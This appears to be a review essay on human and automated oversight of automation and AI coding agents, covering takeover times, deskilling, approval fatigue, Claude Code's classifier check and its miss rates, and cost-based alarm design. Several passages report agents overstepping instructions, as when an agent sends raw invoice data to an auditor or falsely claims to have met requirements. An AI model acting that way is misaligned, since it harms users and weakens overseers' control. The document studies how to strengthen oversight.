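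The objection about the valve is weaker than the others. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson replied that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and used aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam after a faulty altimeter reading led the autothrottle to cut the engines to idle. The autothrottle responded to the reading as designed, but the pilots still had to notice the problem and recover. A supervisor is likely to meet many failures in which automation works correctly on bad information, and a theory that ignores them would be of limited use to her.

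A more serious problem is that only eight crews took part, too few to rule out a loss that would matter in a real plant. A valve stayed open in every scenario, so the failure probably surprised the crews only the first time. The result is a good reason not to assume that the laboratory findings apply fully to expert crews, but it doesn't show that experts are immune.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a deeper objection, which more data of the same kind would not settle. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that anyone can predict control-room performance by adding up experimental results. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. That would be a reasonable research programme, but a designer who has to choose a degree of automation this year will still need some prediction to guide the choice.

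The evidence is thinner still for the general public. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, argues that nobody yet knows whether the trade-off persists, grows or changes when nearly a billion people use generative AI without training for all kinds of tasks. Pak goes too far in describing the classic effects as established only in trained operators, since many of the experiments used students. But those students did only a few set tasks, whereas people use chatbots for everything from tax questions to computer code.

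### How long it takes to regain control

Driving researchers have measured takeovers more often than anyone else. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until an alarm signals the driver to take over. The takeover time is the time between the alarm and the driver's first response, such as gripping the wheel, braking or turning.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the alarm was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They responded later when they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road.

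The average takeover time in urgent situations is a poor guide to how long people need when they can choose their own moment. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over on a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. At that speed a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A manufacturer that bases the warning time on the average driver will give many others too little time.

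Drivers who have taken hold of the controls may also need time to regain full control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took some 35 to 40 seconds to become stable after automation switched off. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before drivers reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but handled the situation worse. A quick response may therefore mean only that the driver had no time to look around first, so a designer who tries to minimise takeover time could make takeovers more dangerous.

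Most of these experiments took place in simulators, and the car usually signaled when the driver should act. A driver who gets no useful warning, like the one in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, has to notice the danger as well as respond to it.

The difference between responding and regaining control is likely to be even larger in office work. A supervisor can stop an AI agent in a second and then spend an hour finding out which files it has changed. Unlike a driver, she usually has that hour, unless the agent has left something half finished that other people are relying on.

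### Losing the skill itself

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on long-term loss of skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

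Bainbridge expected both manual skill and judgement to decline, and singled out the fine timing of manual control. Casner's study of pilots suggests that well-learned manual skills last longer than the judgement needed to use them. If so, an operator who spends her practice time handling the controls may be practising the wrong skill.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covered four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Doctors there used it for only some procedures. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those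 done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained when the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

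But this was an observational study, and something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might well find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Some critics doubted that three months could do much damage to a skill built over decades.

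The short period is a good reason to question the word "deskilling". The doctors may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and looked less actively when it was off. That would harm patients just as much in the meantime, but a reminder might correct it faster than retraining would. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided, far more practice than Bainbridge's short period of manual control in each shift. If the software did cause the decline, occasional unaided work may not be enough to prevent it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, keep their workloads equal, and test them unaided at intervals.

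For software developers, the clearest evidence so far concerns skills that people never learn in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The group with the assistant did not finish reliably faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs when an agent's code goes wrong.

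That experiment covered a single session with an unfamiliar library, so it doesn't show that experienced developers forget what they already know. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of developers who are so distant from the code they review that they struggle to fix even simple problems. These developers may still have their skills but lack current knowledge of the code, which they could regain by reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who learn a job with AI agents may never build the expertise needed to step in. Bainbridge raised the same worry in 1983. Most of the people monitoring automated plants then were former manual operators, and she doubted that later generations would have their skills.

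How people use an assistant also seems to matter. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked it to explain ideas tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

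## What people do when they supervise AI agents

Most of the research in the last two sections is about people who watch radar screens, X-rays, control panels and roads. Researchers have only recently begun to study people who supervise AI agents, and they have mostly studied software developers. Developers adopted agents early, and coding tools can record every approval and interruption.

### How supervision changes with experience

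Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it had to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (unbroken stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

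Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom have anything to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level 5, where the machine waits for the user's agreement, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs the user.

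The figures don't show that experienced users supervise well, though they may. An interruption rate measures how often people stepped in, but not how often they should have. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 of them by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In the next (17%), they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Other users had all the help they needed, or wanted to do the next step themselves. People who found the agent unreliable also probably gave up long before their 750th session, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start.

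People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its customers have built on its models. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this only helps if the agent recognises that it is unsure.

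### Why people approve almost every request

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual requests by reflex and review plans more carefully.

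The two rates measure different things, though. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, while a request to run one command seldom leaves much room for preference. A high approval rate can also be appropriate. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect supervisor will approve 98% of them. To judge whether 97% is too high, we need to know how many requests deserved a refusal.

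Other evidence does point to approval fatigue, although tiredness is only one possible reason for clicking "yes" without reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may reflect habit or hurry rather than growing trust. A designer who treats those approvals as the user's considered preference and offers to stop asking could make a bad habit permanent.

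Users of agents have other work to do besides supervising them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who wants the task finished is usually the one who must judge whether each step is safe. Other work also led people to miss failures in the 1993 flying experiment.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handled users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, which some users call "YOLO mode". In 31 cases the prompt didn't give even a careful, well-rested supervisor enough information to judge the request, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

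In practice, the alternative to a permission prompt that people ignore is often no prompt, because many users let their agents run commands without approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that automatically allows some commands. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

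Developers who review an agent's code carefully may be less careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review is an established part of a developer's work, and the code can still be read later. An action such as deleting data or exposing a password can do damage that never appears in the code.

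In one survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but a survey can't establish that. The participants were also volunteers describing their own habits. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that warning people about the risks will be enough to make them review actions closely.

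Code review records also show a change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have become careless with agent-written code, or learned which of it they could safely accept. To find out which, someone would have to count the faults in the code they approved.

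### A test with dangerous commands

Researchers can measure how often people miss dangerous requests by inserting one that everyone agrees is dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

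The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had worked together, with either able to stop a command, they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed. The testers were therefore a poor backup in this test, perhaps because the commands the check missed were also harder for a person to recognise.

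The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the vigilance decrement, though habit could produce the same pattern. Some of the drop could also come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts had been clicking fastest all along.

Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed, since each tester saw only one among many ordinary commands. Shorter sessions would reduce the misses somewhat, but most would remain.

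These percentages may not apply directly to ordinary work. Anthropic sells the automated check as part of its product and published the results to support making it the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose company's data is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, and a check built to detect such commands may do less well with subtler ones.

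Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

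The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's live services depend on. This advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that people miss 86% of dangerous commands, unless an engineer reviewing a few serious changes to a system she knows does much better than a tester on her fiftieth routine prompt. This seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

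### How automated review works

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated check treats actions differently depending on how much damage they could do:

1. The agent may read and search files without a check. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those changes and undo them later.
2. Other actions go to a classifier, here a second language model that decides whether to allow or block each one. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
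3. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. It reconsiders anything it flags, more slowly, before actually blocking it.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

The second look in step 3 reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick decision alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could easily be 10% or 30%.

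In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar result from a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. These are good cases to escalate to the user, because she is a better judge of what she meant than any classifier.

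Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The tester study suggests that few people may do this. A person who relies on the check may also have lost track of what the system is doing by the time it asks for her input.

Developers seem to want more than prompts or a hidden classifier. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of their answers were firm limits, work they could see or actions they could undo. Being able to undo an action is especially useful because it still works when both the person and the classifier have missed the danger.

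### When the next action is too little to judge

The problem with an action is sometimes not visible in the approval prompt, which shows only that action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

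The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. She can tell that the request breaks her instructions only if she knows what the agent put into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. In a local violation, a reviewer can see the problem in the action itself, as when an agent proposes a payment to a forbidden recipient.

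A supervisor who reads each prompt carefully will catch violations within a single step but not those that build up across steps. She could sensibly approve each step of the invoice workflow based on the information in front of her and still let the raw data out.

To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person used one of four displays and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

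| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary linking earlier steps to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

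According to the linked summary in the invoice case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether sending it would break the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant information at all. The further benefit of the summary is uncertain. After adjustment for other differences, people using it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than people using the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either display.

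Fuller displays also made people more likely to refuse legitimate requests. If a forbidden request counts as the signal and a refusal as the report, the formulas for sensitivity and criterion can separate this effect from better judgment. Between the plain prompt and the linked summary, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. People became better at telling forbidden requests from legitimate ones, but they also needed less evidence to refuse.

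The extra caution and reading would be a burden at work, where nearly all requests are legitimate. At the rates in the experiment, people would refuse about six more of every hundred legitimate requests with the linked summary than with the plain prompt. Someone who answered a hundred prompts a day would also spend nearly half an hour longer on them. It would be sensible to reserve such a display for actions with serious consequences.

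The experiment probably makes all four displays look better than they would in practice. Half of the requests were forbidden, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people who rarely see bad requests would approve a larger share of them. The analysis was also exploratory, and only 20 people used each display.

Automated checks also need the history of the workflow. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which sources. It detected 86% of cumulative violations in a set of test cases. The detection rate fell to 60% when the researchers removed the links between files, and to 20% when they removed the accumulated record of earlier steps.

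### Faster checking and false confidence

A supervisor could instead look through the agent's whole trace, but making the trace easier to use can increase her confidence without improving her accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, which lets a user edit an agent's plan, approve its actions or take over while it browses the web.

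In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can give this impression because a sensible plan looks the same whether the agent carried it out well or badly. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

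The third study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each item to its evidence. When people correctly identified an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one, but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. However, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

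Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern: their linked summary was associated with slightly better-calibrated confidence. The source of the information may explain the difference. Their summaries drew on an independent record of what the agent had done, and every statement in them was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately based their display on the agent's own account, so it showed a green check mark beside a requirement even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Designers who want people to catch an agent's mistakes should be wary of summaries that repeat the agent's claims about its own work.

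### Shortcuts for checking finished work

Many developers do most of their supervision before and after the agent works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits, wrote instructions and agreed on a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, which was less risky because they usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When the agent went off track, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it midway.

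Reviewing the result was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and there was a lot of it. Each correction could also change something elsewhere, so they had to review the code again. They relied on four shortcuts:

- If the plan was good, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
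- When they knew little about a subject, they trusted the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and some are reasonable. Good tests can find faults that a tired reader would miss. Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes, letting agents run freely on prototypes but checking code closely when other systems depended on it. The last shortcut is the hardest to defend, because it leads people to check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit".

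In the interviews, developers described their own behavior, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. A laboratory study gives a better idea of the problems such shortcuts can cause. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

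Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's assurance that she has checked the work is therefore weak evidence that it is sound. The time she spent is a better clue. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing when they fixed it, so an employer who measured diligence by keystrokes could reward people who missed defects.

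Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing the subject may matter more for this kind of checking than experience with the tool, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task containing them came right after one in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but its direction fits the older finding that people become complacent again as a machine keeps working properly.

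Learning the results may have had a more lasting effect. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how their solutions had performed, 51% in the next three. Practice could account for some of this gain. At work, however, a developer may not learn for months, or ever, that she approved a faulty change.

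## Weighing the cost of stepping in against the cost of waiting

To decide whether to stop an agent, a supervisor has to compare the loss that stopping it would cause with the loss she can expect to prevent. Even a poor check may be worth making if the harm would be severe, while a thorough check wastes time if little can go wrong.

### A rule for one decision

Suppose an agent is about to take an action. Let p be the chance that the action causes harm, e the chance that intervening prevents the harm, L the loss if the harm happens, and c the cost of intervening. On average, intervening saves p × e × L, so the supervisor should step in when

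p × e × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c / (e × L).

If a check takes $2 worth of a reviewer's time and a harmful action would cost $5,000, the threshold depends on how many harmful actions she catches:

| Share of harmful actions caught (e) | Check when p is above | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0008 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands | 0.003 | 1 in 340 |
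| 5% | 0.008 | 1 in 125 |

A worse reviewer should check less often, because her check costs the same and prevents less. If 1 action in 250 is harmful, each action carries an expected loss of $20. A reviewer who catches 5% of harmful actions saves $1 of that and costs $2, so her check isn't worth making. The company still faces the $20 loss and should look for better protection. If it could remove the agent's permission to take the action, at a cost of $5 in lost usefulness each time, it would save a net $15 per action.

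The cost of intervening includes the reviewer's time and any harm from delaying other people or leaving a job half finished. Each needless prompt may also make the reviewer less careful with the next one. The loss from waiting should include harm to people outside the company, which an employer may be tempted to leave out. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $50,000, but a small company that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason to prefer the certain one.

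### When harm is faster than a person

When a supervisor only watches, e depends on whether she notices the problem in time and whether stopping still helps. Drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover alarm, and an agent can delete a folder in far less time. In the $2 example, once e falls below 0.0004, the threshold for p rises above 1, so watching isn't worth the money even if harm is certain.

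An approval prompt avoids this race because the agent waits for an answer. If the agent doesn't wait, the designer has to rely on safeguards set up in advance, such as read-only access, a cap on spending, or backups that the agent can't reach. The designer can also delay permanent harm. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, the supervisor has a month to notice the mistake.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

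An agent that isn't sure what its user wants can ask her. Eric Horvitz worked out when a program should ask in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, offered to help, or opened her calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

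Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its value to the user. If g is the probability that she wants the action, then:

expected utility of acting = g × (utility if she wants it) + (1 − g) × (utility if she doesn't)

The same formula, with different utilities, gives the value of asking and of doing nothing. The program should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

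Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a folder of old files, and the utilities are as follows:

| | User wants the folder deleted | User wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, the agent should do nothing if g is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 89%, and delete the folder if it is above 89%. LookOut's users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

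The thresholds also depend on how busy the user is. If interrupting her now would lower both utilities for asking by 0.1, the agent should ask only when it is between 40% and 78% sure. An agent that was 80% sure would delete the folder without asking, although it would have asked if she had been free. This is a bad result for an action that may be impossible to undo, and it comes from assuming that the agent must decide now. Horvitz also considered waiting for a better moment. He found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. An agent could likewise leave the folder alone and do other work until the user is free.

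Waiting can also provide more information. Suppose a supervisor sees something odd and thinks there is a 2% chance that the workflow has gone wrong. Stopping it would cost $50, and letting a faulty workflow run would cost $5,000. If she must decide now, she should stop it, because letting it run has an expected cost of $100. But suppose the next step will show whether anything is wrong, and there is a 10% chance that a faulty workflow will do its damage before she can react. Waiting for that step has an expected cost of about $11. Waiting is better than stopping now as long as the chance of damage before she can react is below about 50%.

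These calculations cover one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points out that Horvitz's approach doesn't extend to long tasks in which an early mistake affects later steps.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

A supervisor can't investigate every action, so she may rely on an automated alarm to tell her which ones deserve attention. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the alarm detects 95% of harmful actions but also goes off for 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, the results would be:

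| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or 1.9%, are real. Harmless actions are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful actions caught. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the alarm caught every harmful action, only 2% of alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

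Laboratory studies can hide this problem because they usually make faults common. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives the example of an alarm that detects 80% of real events and goes off for 40% of harmless ones. If 40 of 100 events are real, 57% of its alerts are correct. If only 1 event in 1,000 were real, 0.2% of its alerts would be correct.

Many workplace alarms are wrong most of the time. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the alerts about possible collisions between aircraft en route were a nuisance to air traffic controllers. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that a West African system produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and that experts judged 313 of them to be false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness,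 and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research that found between 86% and 99.5% of patient monitor alarms to be false.

But an alarm can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. In the example with 100,000 actions, an alert raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1.9%. The alert is still probably false, but ignoring it would be a mistake because 1.9% is well above the threshold for a $2 check. Without an alert, the chance of harm is about 1 in 19,000, well below the threshold. If the reviewer recognises half of the harmful actions she looks at, checking everything would cost $200,000 and prevent $250,000 in losses, while checking only the alerts would cost about $10,000 and prevent $237,500.

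### Where to set the alarm

A designer who gets complaints about false alarms may want to make the alarm less sensitive to suspicious evidence. Signal detection theory applies to alarms as well as to people, and can show whether this is a good idea. An alarm's criterion can take the form of a ratio β, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the action is harmful than if it is harmless before the alarm goes off. In its general form, the best criterion is:

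β = (1 − p) / p × (value of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The first fraction shows why rare faults call for a stricter criterion, and the second why expensive ones call for a more lenient one. If every alert leads to a $2 check that prevents the loss, the second fraction is simply $2 divided by the loss minus $2. The table applies the formula to an alarm with the same sensitivity as the one above, assuming that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width:

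| Loss from a harmful action | Best β | Harmful actions detected | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.0 | 89% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.0 | 95% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| $5,000 | 0.4 | 97% | 8.6% | 1.1% |

For a loss of $5,000, the alarm should go off more often than it does now, even though 99% of its alerts would be false. This only makes sense if people keep responding properly to the alerts. If so many false alarms make them stop looking, the stricter setting, which triggers fewer alerts, may prevent more harm.

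### How people respond to alerts and to silence

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance means holding back when it is silent. Frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, and frequent missed faults should reduce reliance. Ideally, a supervisor would adjust each one separately. If an alarm never misses a fault, she can safely ignore the display while it is silent, however many false alarms it gives.

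People don't seem to do this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while checking a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The others had an alarm that was right 60% of the time, and they knew which kind of mistake it would make. One version of this alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

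The students with false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings (d′ of 2.0) than those whose alarm missed failures (2.6) or those with no alarm (3.0). They also steered worse than students with a perfect alarm even before any alert, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Missed failures appeared to reduce only students' reliance on the alarm's silence.

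Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their experiment may not support such a general conclusion, because half of the trials contained a failure and all mistakes were about equally serious. At work, a single miss may do more harm than hundreds of false alarms. But the result still suggests that a supervisor who keeps getting pointless warnings may lose confidence in the whole system, including the parts that work.

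Whether people respond to an alert also depends on whether they can check it. Schuler describes four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. When few alarms were real and participants had no way to check them, they ignored many. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was real, even if checking took extra effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when their other work became more demanding.

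Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies fits this pattern. For every 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were real, the rate at which people followed alerts without checking rose by about 7 points, and the rate at which they checked fell by about 5 points. People switched from mostly checking to mostly following when roughly 70% of the alerts were real. Only three of the studies supplied data on checking, so the 70% figure is uncertain.

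Manzey's results are another reason for an AI agent's prompts to show what a command will do, and not merely to call it risky.

### How accurate does an aid need to be?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of people who used an imperfect diagnostic aid while doing other work. They concluded that people did better with an aid than without one if it was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse if it was right less often.

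This number is less certain than it looks, though designers often treat it as a minimum standard. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analyzed 12 studies more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration and put the crossover at 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). They found no statistically reliable link between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were real.

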